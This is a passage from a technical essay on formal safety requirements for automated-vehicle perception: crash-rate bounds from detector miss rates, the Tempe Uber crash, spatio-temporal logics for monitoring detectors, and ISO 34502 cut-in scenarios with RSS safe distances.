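An hour of driving contains 36,000 states, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one crash in 125 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash in 5,000 km. Counting approaches gives the same result, since a car at that speed makes 80 of them in an hour. If 13 misses are enough to cause a crash, the bound triples.

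Human drivers do far better. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (*MTBF Model for AVs*, 2022) calculate from German accident statistics that motorway drivers have one accident with severe or fatal injuries about every 130,000 hours. They suggest a target of one every 1 to 10 million hours for automated vehicles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) considers a stricter target for perception, fewer than 10⁻⁹ safety-critical mistakes per hour.

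The 0.008 is an upper bound and includes very mild crashes, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. If detection is interrupted for exactly five frames at the worst moment, the car hits the stopped one at about 5 km/h. Oboril and colleagues treat a collision as severe if the speed difference exceeds 30 km/h. By the braking equation, an impact at that speed requires an interruption of at least 1.06 s, or 20 misses. Under the paper's assumptions, interruptions of 20 or more misses would occur about once in 400,000 hours, which is better than the human figure. Salay and colleagues suggest handling severity this way, with a parallel argument for each severity level.

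Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to derive a detector requirement from a risk budget. Suppose a company allows 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour for this hazard. With 80 approaches an hour, the probability of 14 or more misses must be at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per approach, and the binomial sum then gives a permitted miss rate of 3.8%, or about one frame in 26. Reducing the miss rate from 6.7% to 3.8% would make approaches in normal scenes about 900 times safer. Such a large gain from a modest improvement is suspect because it comes entirely from the assumption that misses are independent.

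### The same car, missed in every frame

Misses caused by an object's appearance tend to persist from frame to frame, like the false reports at the crossing. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate to treat misses in different frames as independent for "typical" cars, but they expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to miss it in all later frames. They write that such cars need a different formula for getting from single misses to sequences of misses.

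In the extreme case, all the misses come from cars that the detector never detects. With a miss rate of 6.7%, 6.7% of approaches then end in a crash, about 5,800 times the binomial result for normal scenes. Combining normal and crowded scenes gives 7%, or 5.6 crashes an hour, 700 times the paper's total.

Real detectors lie somewhere between the two extremes. But if even one stopped car in 10,000 were never detected by PointPillars, those cars alone would cause as many crashes as the paper estimates in total. At one in 1,000, they would cause ten times as many. The test cannot rule out either rate, because it used only 1,546 frames and evaluated each one separately.

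Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from another dataset and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The average miss lasted 5.7 frames, or just over a second at five frames a second. The detector found around 90% of objects, so if misses had been independent from frame to frame, the average would have been 1.1 frames. Three events are too few for a reliable estimate of how long misses last, but misses also clustered in SMIRK's results.

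Separating the test data by conditions helps with some of these dependencies. In an example from Salay and colleagues, position errors caused by rain may be independent of each other while it is raining, so engineers can calculate a separate binomial sum for rainy drives. Position errors caused by a reflective car body continue for as long as that car is in view, so separating the data by weather does not make them independent.

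### Other ways to treat repeated misses

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the stopped-car case with a camera-based detector and more varied weather. They mention the nine frames of tracker memory and the five further misses, but leave both out of the calculation. Instead, they count every hazardous miss in a single frame as a crash, so they don't need to assume that misses are independent. With a miss rate of 0.23, their upper bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per state, or 18 per hour. The bound is cautious, but far too high to show that the car is safe.

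Their main contribution is a monitor that learns which conditions make the detector unreliable. It describes these conditions in readable rules based on weather, time of day and image quality, and engineers can exclude the worst conditions from the operational design domain. The monitor caught none of the hazardous misses that remained (a safety gain of 0.0).

Driving simulations confirm that the length of a gap in detection matters more than the number of missed frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, while the length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

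*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) models such gaps with a Markov chain, in which the probability of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it a moment earlier. It estimates these probabilities separately for different zones around the car and degrees of occlusion, using nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore.

A simple Markov chain model of the stopped car shows that even modest persistence in misses undermines the binomial result. Suppose the detector still misses 6.7% of frames, but after each miss it has an 80% chance of missing the next frame. The average run of misses then lasts five frames, and about 3% of approaches contain 14 misses in a row. This is almost 3,000 times the binomial result for normal scenes, even without counting approaches where the 14 misses are scattered.

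A Markov chain of this kind still underestimates the risk from unusual cars. Piazzoni and colleagues' model accounts for a vehicle's zone and occlusion but not its appearance, so it gives an oddly shaped trailer the same chance of being detected again after a miss as an ordinary hatchback in the same place.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) treats an overlooked hazard as a single episode from which the system may recover after a short time. In its experiments, the driving policy's failure rate affected safety far more than the other parameters, including late recovery. The paper's explanation is that perception failures were rare in the model. It remains uncertain whether they are rare for the stopped car.

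A second sensor could help with cars that the lidar never detects. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* relies on approximate independence between sensing subsystems rather than between frames. This assumption is more plausible because a radar may still detect a car whose shape causes a lidar detector to miss it. If each sensor misses one stopped car in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. But heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once, so this assumption also needs testing.

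Testers can avoid assumptions about successive frames by treating each whole approach as one trial and checking the counting formula on it. Salay and colleagues consider this difficult because violations are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 10,000 violates the formula, a tester needs about 30,000 approaches without a violation, involving many different stopped cars. At 80 approaches an hour, that takes 375 hours of driving. Showing that the system meets the budget of 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour would take 3 million hours.

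## The 2018 Tempe collision and logics that track individual objects

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to test automated driving struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at night and approached her at about 72 km/h. It detected her 5.6 s before the impact and tracked her to the end, so a limit on missed frames would not have prevented the collision. During those 5.6 s, the software repeatedly changed her classification but never classified her correctly.

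The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The investigators also reconstructed what the perception software reported in the last seconds before the impact.

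### One pedestrian, three wrong classes

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
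| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software gave each object a goal based on its class, then combined that goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, normally had the goal of following that lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the positions it had recorded under the old class. That left a single position, which could not show that the woman was moving sideways. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

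When a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, as at 3.9 s and 2.5 s, the prediction was still wrong, because the software assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane. The class "pedestrian" might have helped. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing path from their measured velocity if it classified them as pedestrians continuously. It never did so here, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

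The software detected an emergency 1.2 s before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The correct prediction came too late for the car to stop within the software's own braking limits. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and the deceleration could grow by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 s to build up. Stopping from 72 km/h within these limits takes 42 m, and the car was 42 m from the point of impact about 2.2 s before the collision. The software therefore had 3.4 s from the first detection to predict that the woman would enter the car's lane, but it took 4.4 s.

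Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, use the crash to motivate a requirement that a newly detected object must get a class within 1 s and keep that class until the object disappears. They don't derive the 1 s limit from a vehicle's dynamics. In Tempe, that limit would have left 2.4 s to predict the pedestrian's path, which is probably enough.

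### Where plain STL stops

For a single object, STL can express most of this requirement. If "class" is a signal that holds the object's current class, then

G ( class = cyclist → G class = cyclist )

forbids a cyclist from becoming anything else, and a similar formula covers each of the other classes. This works for SMIRK, where there is at most one pedestrian. On a real street, the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, explain that an engineer can create separate STL signals for a fixed number of objects, but not for arbitrarily many. The signals of a car that has driven out of view also have no values.

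STL also cannot compare a measured value with its own earlier value. Another requirement from Hekmatnejad and colleagues is that the confidence in an object's class must not fall by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops. The earlier confidence value differs for every object and frame, so no fixed threshold can replace it.

Researchers introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to fill both gaps. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on the method, describes its two main additions:

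- Quantifiers range over the objects in a frame. "∀a" means "for every object a in this frame", and "∃a" means "for at least one".
- A freeze operator stores the current time. "∀a@x" selects each object in turn and stores the frame as x, so that a later part of the formula can refer back to a's class or confidence in that frame.

The logic assumes that a tracker gives each object a unique identity number that stays the same from frame to frame.

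Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended TQTL into Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which also treats each bounding box as a region. A formula can take the intersection or union of two regions, measure a region's area, and compare boxes from different frames. A specification can therefore require that an object not jump across the image, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point.

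### Building the class requirement

The formula begins by selecting every object in every frame:

G ∀a@x ( … )

Suppose that object a already has a class in frame x. From then on, any object with the same identity must have that class:

G ∀b ( b = a → class(b) = class(a) )

Here "b = a" means that a and b have the same identity number. Because the formula has stored frame x, class(a) is a's class in that frame, while class(b) is b's class in the later frame.

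If object a has no class yet, it must get one within a second:

F ( now − x ≤ 1 s ∧ G ∃b ( b = a ∧ class(b) ≠ none ) )

The whole requirement joins the two cases:

G ∀a@x ( (class(a) = none → F ( now − x ≤ 1 s ∧ G ∃b ( b = a ∧ class(b) ≠ none ) )) ∧ (class(a) ≠ none → G ∀b ( b = a → class(b) = class(a) )) )

Hekmatnejad and colleagues give this formula in different notation. Their English sentence includes "until it disappears", but neither half of the formula expresses this condition. In the first half, "always, there exists" requires the object to be present in every frame up to the end of the recording, so a pedestrian who gets a class after 0.2 s and later walks out of view violates it. Replacing the inner part with ∀b ( b = a → class(b) ≠ none ) fixes this, because it requires nothing of frames that don't contain the object.

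The second half has the opposite problem. The formula requires a pedestrian who disappears behind a van and returns with the same identity to also return with the same class, while the English sentence stops applying when they disappear. The formula is probably closer to what a safety engineer wants, since classifying the returning pedestrian as a vehicle would disrupt the path prediction.

### Six frames from KITTI

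Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried their formulas on six successive images from the KITTI driving dataset. The neural network SqueezeDet detected and classified the objects, and the team added the identity numbers by hand. They assumed a rate of 25 frames a second, so the six frames span 0.2 s.

| Object | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | Car | Car | Car | Car | Car |
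| 2 | Cyclist | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
| 3 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | – | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Pedestrian | – | – | Car | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | Pedestrian | – | – |

SqueezeDet assigns a class to every detection immediately, so the half of the formula with the 1 s deadline holds vacuously. The other half fails in frame 2, when object 2's label changes from cyclist to pedestrian. The bounding box hardly changes, so this is a real misclassification.

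The other violations occur instead because two different things share a number. In frame 4, object 2 is labeled a pedestrian again, but its box has become half as wide and nearly matches the box of object 3 in the previous frame. The detector has lost the cyclist, and the cyclist's number has passed to another box. Object 4 is labeled a pedestrian in frame 0 and a car in frame 3 for the same reason.

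The reverse happens with object 3. It moves about 350 pixels to the right in the 0.04 s between frames 0 and 1, so the number 3 has clearly passed from one person to another. The class formula allows this because both boxes have the class "pedestrian".

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement if it is too strict, for example so that an object needs the correct class in four out of five frames. Object 2 would still fail, because it is classified as a cyclist in only three frames of either five-frame window.

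CPS-VO's research project summary, *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, describes another relaxation. When the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, for the next five frames it must either still report that cyclist or report a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. The version in the Arizona State University patent requires a confidence above 0.6 in both cases.

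Oddly, this relaxed formula accepts frame 2, where the cyclist is relabelled as a pedestrian, because the new box is centred 37 pixels from the old one and has a confidence of 0.65. It rejects frame 1, where the class is correct, because the confidence is only 0.57 and the nearest pedestrian is far away. The relaxation suits a path predictor that treats cyclists and pedestrians alike, but Uber's software would have discarded the object's history in frame 2.

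### Comparing boxes as well as classes

A requirement that boxes overlap from frame to frame can reveal when a tracker swaps identities. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use one to check that the frame rate is high enough. Over three frames, the box of every detected car must overlap its original position by at least 10% of its area. They report that the six KITTI frames satisfy this requirement. The frames do satisfy it as worded in English, because the boxes of object 1 barely move and object 4 is a car in only one frame. But the printed formula covers every object, not just cars, and object 3 violates it in frame 1.

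Overlap doesn't reveal every swap. When object 2 takes over the narrower box in frame 4, that box lies entirely within the old one, so the overlap is 100% of the new box.

An engineer who doesn't trust the identity numbers can use overlap instead, and require that any two boxes in successive frames that overlap enough have the same class. The version that Hekmatnejad and colleagues sketch doesn't suit this requirement, because it compares only boxes whose classes already agree. Without that condition, the overlap threshold must be high enough to keep neighbouring objects apart. In frame 0, SqueezeDet draws a pedestrian's box inside the cyclist's box, and their intersection over union is 0.50. The cyclist's boxes before and after the real misclassification have an intersection over union of 0.76. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two cases in these frames, but there may be no threshold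 that works on a crowded pavement.

### Checks that need no ground truth

All these formulas are consistency conditions, so they need no labelled images. The engineering school USC Viterbi describes such requirements as "sanity conditions".

Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), applied TQTL to the detectors SqueezeDet and YOLO. The most common violations were missed and misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common. One cyclist seen from behind was misclassified as a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line.

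The same method can also check human labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated KITTI's labels as the output of a perception system. Their formula requires that if a high-confidence object disappears away from the edge of the image, another object is hiding it. They used it to examine the label "largely occluded" in KITTI's 21 tracking sequences and found inconsistencies in 17. In one sequence of 390 images, the program found three suspect labels in less than two seconds. In each case, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" between consecutive frames. That can happen on a real road, so a person still has to check the images to decide whether a label is wrong.

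A later frame can also reveal that a detector missed an object in an earlier one. In a pair of lidar scans from the nuScenes dataset, an approaching car is visible to the camera both times, but it has no lidar points in the first scan and so is not detected. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a formula that requires any car approaching on the road ahead to have been present in the previous frame. The second scan violates this requirement because the car was not detected in the first. Like any consistency condition, the formula would have held if the lidar had missed the car in both scans.

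### What monitoring costs

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula on a recording is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted group of formulas that a program can check in polynomial time. A formula belongs to this group if it uses no stored object or time inside the scope of a second freeze operator. The class requirement qualifies because it stores only object a and frame x, but the group excludes a formula that compares an object's confidence with stored values from two earlier frames.

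Even within this group, the upper bound on the time grows with the square of the number of frames. It also grows with the number of objects per frame raised to the power of the number of nested object variables. The class requirement nests two variables, a and b, so doubling the number of objects per frame can quadruple the time.

The team measured the actual times on a laptop, using recordings with up to 24 objects per frame:

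| Requirement | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Every object stays inside a fixed rectangle | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
| At some point, an object moves to the right | 0.13 s | 11.3 s |
| Every object keeps its position and size (boxes compared frame by frame) | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
| Every object keeps its position and size (intersection of all its boxes equals their union) | 0.006 s | 0.18 s |
| An object that vanishes away from the edge is hidden by another | 2.23 s | 46.9 s |

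The third and fourth rows express nearly the same requirement, but the fourth row's formula is about 360 times faster on 200 frames, so the formula can affect speed more than the computer does.

In a separate test of the occlusion formula, which has three nested object variables, the team increased the number of objects from 5 to 40 while keeping the recording at 25 frames. The running time rose from 0.06 s to 20 s. Each doubling of the number of objects multiplied the running time by between five and eight, roughly in line with the predicted factor of eight.

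At 10 frames a second, 200 frames are only 20 s of driving. If the checking time for the slowest formula in the table kept growing with the square of the number of frames, an hour's drive would take 24 days to check. Cutting the drive into short clips avoids this, but the program then cannot compare an object's class across two clips. Hekmatnejad and colleagues plan to first search long recordings for interesting stretches using SpRE, a simpler and faster pattern language. SpRE cannot quantify over objects' classes or confidences, so it can narrow the search but not replace the full formula.

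### PerceMon, a monitor for live data

Balakrishnan and colleagues built PerceMon to check perception formulas while a system runs. It uses an extension of TQTL that adds regions and is closely related to STPL. PerceMon keeps a short buffer of recent frames and re-evaluates the formula whenever a new frame arrives, so it accepts only formulas that need a limited number of past and future frames.

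The original class requirement doesn't qualify, because its "always" extends to the end of the drive. An engineer can rewrite it to compare each object's class with its class in the previous frame, which needs a buffer of only two frames. The rewritten version reports a change as soon as it happens, but misses one that occurs while the object is out of view.

The team connected PerceMon to the driving simulator CARLA, the detector YOLO and the tracker DeepSORT. In one scenario, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, much as in Tempe. In another, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. PerceMon monitored two requirements:

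- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, it must have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
- The box of every object must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

| Average number of objects | Time per frame, first requirement | Time per frame, second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
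| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At 10 frames a second, 0.63 ms is less than 1% of the time available per frame. But going from five to ten objects increased the time about 27-fold for one requirement and 39-fold for the other, much more than the factor of four that two object variables would suggest. The measurements stop at ten objects, but if each further doubling had the same effect, 40 objects would take about half a second or more per frame, which is too long for a live monitor.

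Balakrishnan and colleagues report computing times but not how often the monitor raised an alarm or whether the alarms were justified. The first requirement would produce some false alarms. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image and the detector recognises them at once with high confidence, the detection violates the requirement because the pedestrian was not in the previous frame.

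The second requirement has a mistake in its printed formula, which has the form

∀a ∃b ( b = a → the boxes overlap )

where b ranges over the objects in the previous frame. Any object b other than a satisfies the implication vacuously, so the formula holds for every object as long as the previous frame contains something else. Replacing "∃b" with "∀b" gives the intended meaning. Neither requirement mentions classes, so neither would have detected the changes of class in Tempe.

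### The class requirement applied to Tempe

The NTSB timeline contains enough detail to check the class requirement against the crash. The result depends on the identity numbers and on whether "other" is a class or means the object has no class yet. The published timeline omits the identity numbers but records that the software treated the first lidar detection as a new object.

| Assumption | First violation |
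|---|---|
| The woman has one identity from the radar detection onwards | 5.2 s before impact |
| She gets a new identity at the first lidar detection, and "other" is a class | 4.2 s |
| She gets a new identity at the first lidar detection, and "other" means no class | 3.8 s |
| She gets a new identity at every change of class, and "other" is a class | None |

In the third row, the system first assigns her a class exactly 1.0 s after the lidar detects her, which just meets the deadline. The violation occurs later, when the class begins to alternate.

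In the first three rows, a live monitor would have raised the alarm in time. At 5.2 s the car was about 100 m away and could have stopped by braking at 2 m/s². At 3.8 s it was about 73 m away and needed 2.7 m/s², which is still gentle braking. But a car that braked at every change of class would brake constantly, given that SqueezeDet's output violated the requirement within 0.1 s on an ordinary street. The formula is more useful for testing. Uber's engineers could have run it on earlier drives to find out how often the software was discarding an object's history.

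In the last row, every object keeps the same class for as long as it exists, so the formula holds throughout the crash. A developer might well choose this design, because there is little reason to keep an object's ID number once the tracker discards its history. The version based on overlapping boxes would still detect the changes if it compared objects of different classes.

A stable but wrong class would also satisfy the formula. If the software had classified the woman as "other" throughout, it would have treated her as stationary in every frame and disregarded her until she was in the car's path. This run would satisfy the formula if "other" counts as a class, but would violate the deadline after one second if "other" means no class. An engineer formalising the requirement should therefore treat "other" as no class.

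The formula even treats corrections as violations, so software that never corrects a mistake satisfies it more easily. If the software had changed the woman's class from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" at 4.5 s and kept that class, it would have violated the formula, although the change might have saved her life.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes. NTSB reports that Uber then ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. That version classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 s before it. The correct classification came 1.1 s after the original radar detection, so this version would miss the 1 s deadline but still have ample room to stop.

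With the history preserved, a change of class also does much less harm. The class requirement is thus tied to one design of path predictor, just as the limit of 14 misses was tied to one tracker. A requirement on the predicted path is closer to the hazard:

G ( object on a collision course → F[0, 3.4 s] predicted path enters the car's lane )

The 3.4 s comes from the earlier braking calculation and applies only to this car, at this speed and with this detection distance. The original software violates the formula because it took 4.4 s to make its prediction. Testers can evaluate the formula on a recording without labelling object classes, since the object's later positions show where it went. A live monitor cannot evaluate it when the object is first detected, because nobody knows then whether the object is on a collision course.

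## ISO 34502 driving scenarios: stating when a requirement applies

Every formula in the earlier cases requires something only in a certain situation, such as a pedestrian near a crossing or a stopped car ahead. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), systematically catalogues such situations for motorways. It defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. The scenario analysis deliberately leaves out the weaknesses of particular systems, such as a classifier that mislabels objects, so that the same catalogue can serve different vehicles. The catalogue can therefore supply the "if" part of a perception requirement, but the "then" part has to come from elsewhere. One of the standard's example test objectives does limit incorrectly perceived objects to fewer than one "per y hours",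 but it gives no value for y.

In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote the standard's traffic scenarios in STL. They left out the standard's disturbances of perception, such as light reflections, and of vehicle control, such as strong wind.

### 24 scenarios from nine parts

The standard builds each traffic scenario by choosing one option from each row:

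| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Road | Main roadway, merge zone, departure zone |
| Subject car (the one under test) | Keeps its lane, changes lane |
| Other car | Cuts in, cuts out, accelerates, decelerates |

This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios. The formulas have the same structure:

scenario = safe start ∧ road ∧ initial condition ∧ subject car's behaviour ∧ other car's behaviour

Because the road is a separate module, the same eight combinations of behaviour work for all three types of road. The safe start and the definition of danger are the same throughout.

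Early versions of the formulas did not require the situation to be safe at the start, so most of them were trivially true on some recordings. This happened because of the operator "until". For example, "the subject car keeps its lane until danger arises" is true immediately if the cars are already dangerously close when the recording begins.

### Danger as a distance

The team's first definition of danger was also too loose. Their debugging tool, which generates example runs that satisfy a formula, produced one in which two cars were too far apart to affect each other. The team switched to a definition based on the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

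RSS assumes the worst case that it considers reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time ρ and only then brakes, more gently than the front car. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which they still don't collide:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2·b_gentle) − v_f² / (2·b_hard)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's acceleration. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the response time runs from the moment the front car starts braking to the moment the rear car starts to respond. It therefore includes any delay in perception.

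Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with an acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s²:

- With a response time of 0.5 s, d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.
- With a response time of 1.0 s, d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The extra half second adds 16.1 m, more than the 10 m a car at 20 m/s covers in that time. The rest comes from the speed the rear car gains, which lengthens both its path during the delay and its braking distance. At 10 frames a second, each frame of delay adds about 3.2 m.

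Position errors use up the same distance. If the network reports the front car 3 m farther away than it is, the subject car follows 3 m too closely. Suppose that the actual gap is 45 m:

| Response time | Safe distance | Position error that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 10.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 4.6 m |
| 0.6 s | 43.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.7 s | 46.7 m | None |

An engineer therefore cannot choose the time bound and the magnitude bound separately. A position error of 5 m is acceptable with a response time of 0.3 s but not with 0.5 s. Speed errors also count. If the network reports the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the calculated safe distance is 5.3 m too short, which exceeds the total error allowed with a response time of 0.5 s.

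The result also depends on how hard the front car can brake. If it can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance for a response time of 0.5 s rises to 45.4 m. With no limit on the front car's braking, the distance is 65.4 m, the same as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because normal traffic becomes impossible if they are too cautious, and optimistic values invalidate the safety proof.

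They also propose measuring error differently in the two directions. Along the road, they use a percentage of the distance, because affordable sensors can achieve an error of 10% at 150 m but not 10 cm. Sideways, they use fractions of a lane width, because a sideways error of 5 m at 150 m is only 3.3% of the distance but can make a car stopped in the lane appear to be on the roadside.

### A cut-in as a formula

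The first scenario in the standard is a cut-in on the main roadway while the subject car keeps its lane. Let L be the subject car's initial lane. Two cars are "too close" if the gaps along the road and sideways are both below their safe values, and "danger" means that they stay too close for at least D seconds, written G[0,D] too close. The formula joins these conditions with "and":

| Module | Condition |
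|---|---|
| Safe start | G[0, 0.6 s] ¬too close |
| Road | Both cars are on the main roadway |
| Subject car | (subject car in L) U danger |
| Other car | ¬(both in L) ∧ F ( danger ∧ F[0,D] (both in L ∧ other car ahead) ) |

This scenario needs no further initial condition. The formula in the last row holds when the two cars are not both in lane L at first, and at some point danger arises and the other car is ahead in L at that moment or within D seconds.

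Suppose the subject car is driving at 20 m/s and the other car is 15 m ahead in the next lane at 18 m/s. With Reimann and colleagues' parameters, the safe distance along the road is 37 m, so the cars are already too close in that direction. If the lanes are 3.5 m apart and the cars 1.8 m wide, the sideways gap is 1.7 m, which is enough because two cars driving straight need only 1.1 m. If the other car then drifts towards L at 1 m/s, the required sideways gap rises to 2.6 m, so danger begins immediately. The other car's side crosses the lane marking 0.85 s later, and the formula is satisfied.

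The scenario formula is still unsuitable as the "if" part of a perception requirement. Because "eventually" looks ahead, the formula is already true at the start, when both cars are driving safely in their own lanes. "If the scenario holds, report the car within T seconds" would set a deadline that might pass before the cut-in begins. The requirement needs a trigger instead. Let "onset" be true in the frame in which the other car, still ahead, first becomes too close:

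G ( onset → F[0,T] (reported ∧ error ≤ m) )

In this example, starting the clock when the other car crosses the lane marking would allow 0.85 s more, which is longer than many of the time bounds in question.

The response time now affects both halves of the formula. Reimann and colleagues set it to 0.6 s. If the brakes need 0.4 s, as in the earlier examples, 0.2 s is left for perception and planning, which is two frames at 10 frames a second. If the whole response takes 0.8 s, the definition of "too close" also has to change, because the safe distance between two cars at 20 m/s rises from 32.0 m to 40.6 m. Even a response within 0.6 s doesn't guarantee that the subject car avoids a collision, because the other driver may cut in at any distance.

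The robustness value of "too close" is misleading as well. The formula requires the gap to be at least zero and at most the safe distance, so its robustness value is the smaller of those two margins. If the safe distance is 40 m, a gap of 20 m scores 20 and a gap of 2 m scores only 2, as if the near-collision were less dangerous. The team corrects this by comparing the reciprocals of the distances, which grow as the cars get closer.

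### Which words needed a decision

The team tested the formulas on highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic recorded by drones. They found 99,656 pairs of cars that became too close at some point, and kept the 32,398 that had first been safe for 0.6 s. They could test seven of the 24 scenarios, because the dataset has no merge or departure zones and their program could not handle the one scenario with three cars.

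| Reading of the standard | Pairs matched by at least one scenario | Cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| As worded | 74.2% | 4,091 |
| Actual braking or accelerating also counts | 93.5% | 4,091 |
| Cars alongside or cutting in behind also count | 96.1% | 9,364 |

In the standard, "deceleration" means that the other car is slower than the subject car. A car ahead that brakes from 35 to 30 m/s is therefore not decelerating if the subject car is driving at 28 m/s. Under this definition, acceleration and deceleration are the same event seen from two cars, because a slower car ahead has a faster car behind it. The two scenarios each matched 21,941 pairs, presumably because the data includes each pair in both orders.

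The first version of "ahead of" required the whole of the other car to be in front of the subject car, while the relaxed version compares only the positions of the two cars' front ends.

The team used the same definition of danger to select the pairs and to write the formulas, which makes the 96.1% less impressive. Their reported precision of 100% also follows from the definitions. Nobody labelled the recordings by hand, so the test shows that the seven scenarios together cover most dangerous encounters, but not that each scenario matches what a driver would call, for example, a cut-in. Other definitions give very different counts on the same dataset. One gives 144 cut-ins with a time to collision under 4 s, and 7,219 when the following car is less than 2 s behind. Reimann and colleagues compare the 7,219 with their own 9,364, but the 7,219 includes only cars that enter in front, and their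 own count of those is 4,091.

The parameters also affect the counts. The team set gentle braking at 6 m/s² to match a German rule of thumb that the safe distance in metres is half the speed in km/h. With this value, the formula gives 48 m at 100 km/h. With 4 m/s², it would give 88 m, and many more pairs would count as dangerous.

### Requirements that never apply

When the "if" part of a requirement is too narrow, most runs never meet it and so satisfy the requirement vacuously. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured how often this happens with a simulated automatic gearbox. One requirement forbids shifting from second gear to first and back within 2.5 s. In 1,989 of 2,000 runs, the gearbox never shifted from second to first, so only 11 runs tested the requirement. Only 6 runs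 tested another requirement, and only 4 tested a third.

Their remedy is to check each run against a second formula, which states that the "if" part never becomes true. For the cut-in, this formula is G ¬onset. The tester can discard any run that satisfies the second formula.

The requirement with only four useful runs has a further problem. In English, the vehicle must exceed a speed of 80 within 10 s, "and from that point on" engine speed must stay below 4,500. The printed formula replaces "and" with "implies":

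F[0,10] ( speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] engine speed ≤ 4,500 )

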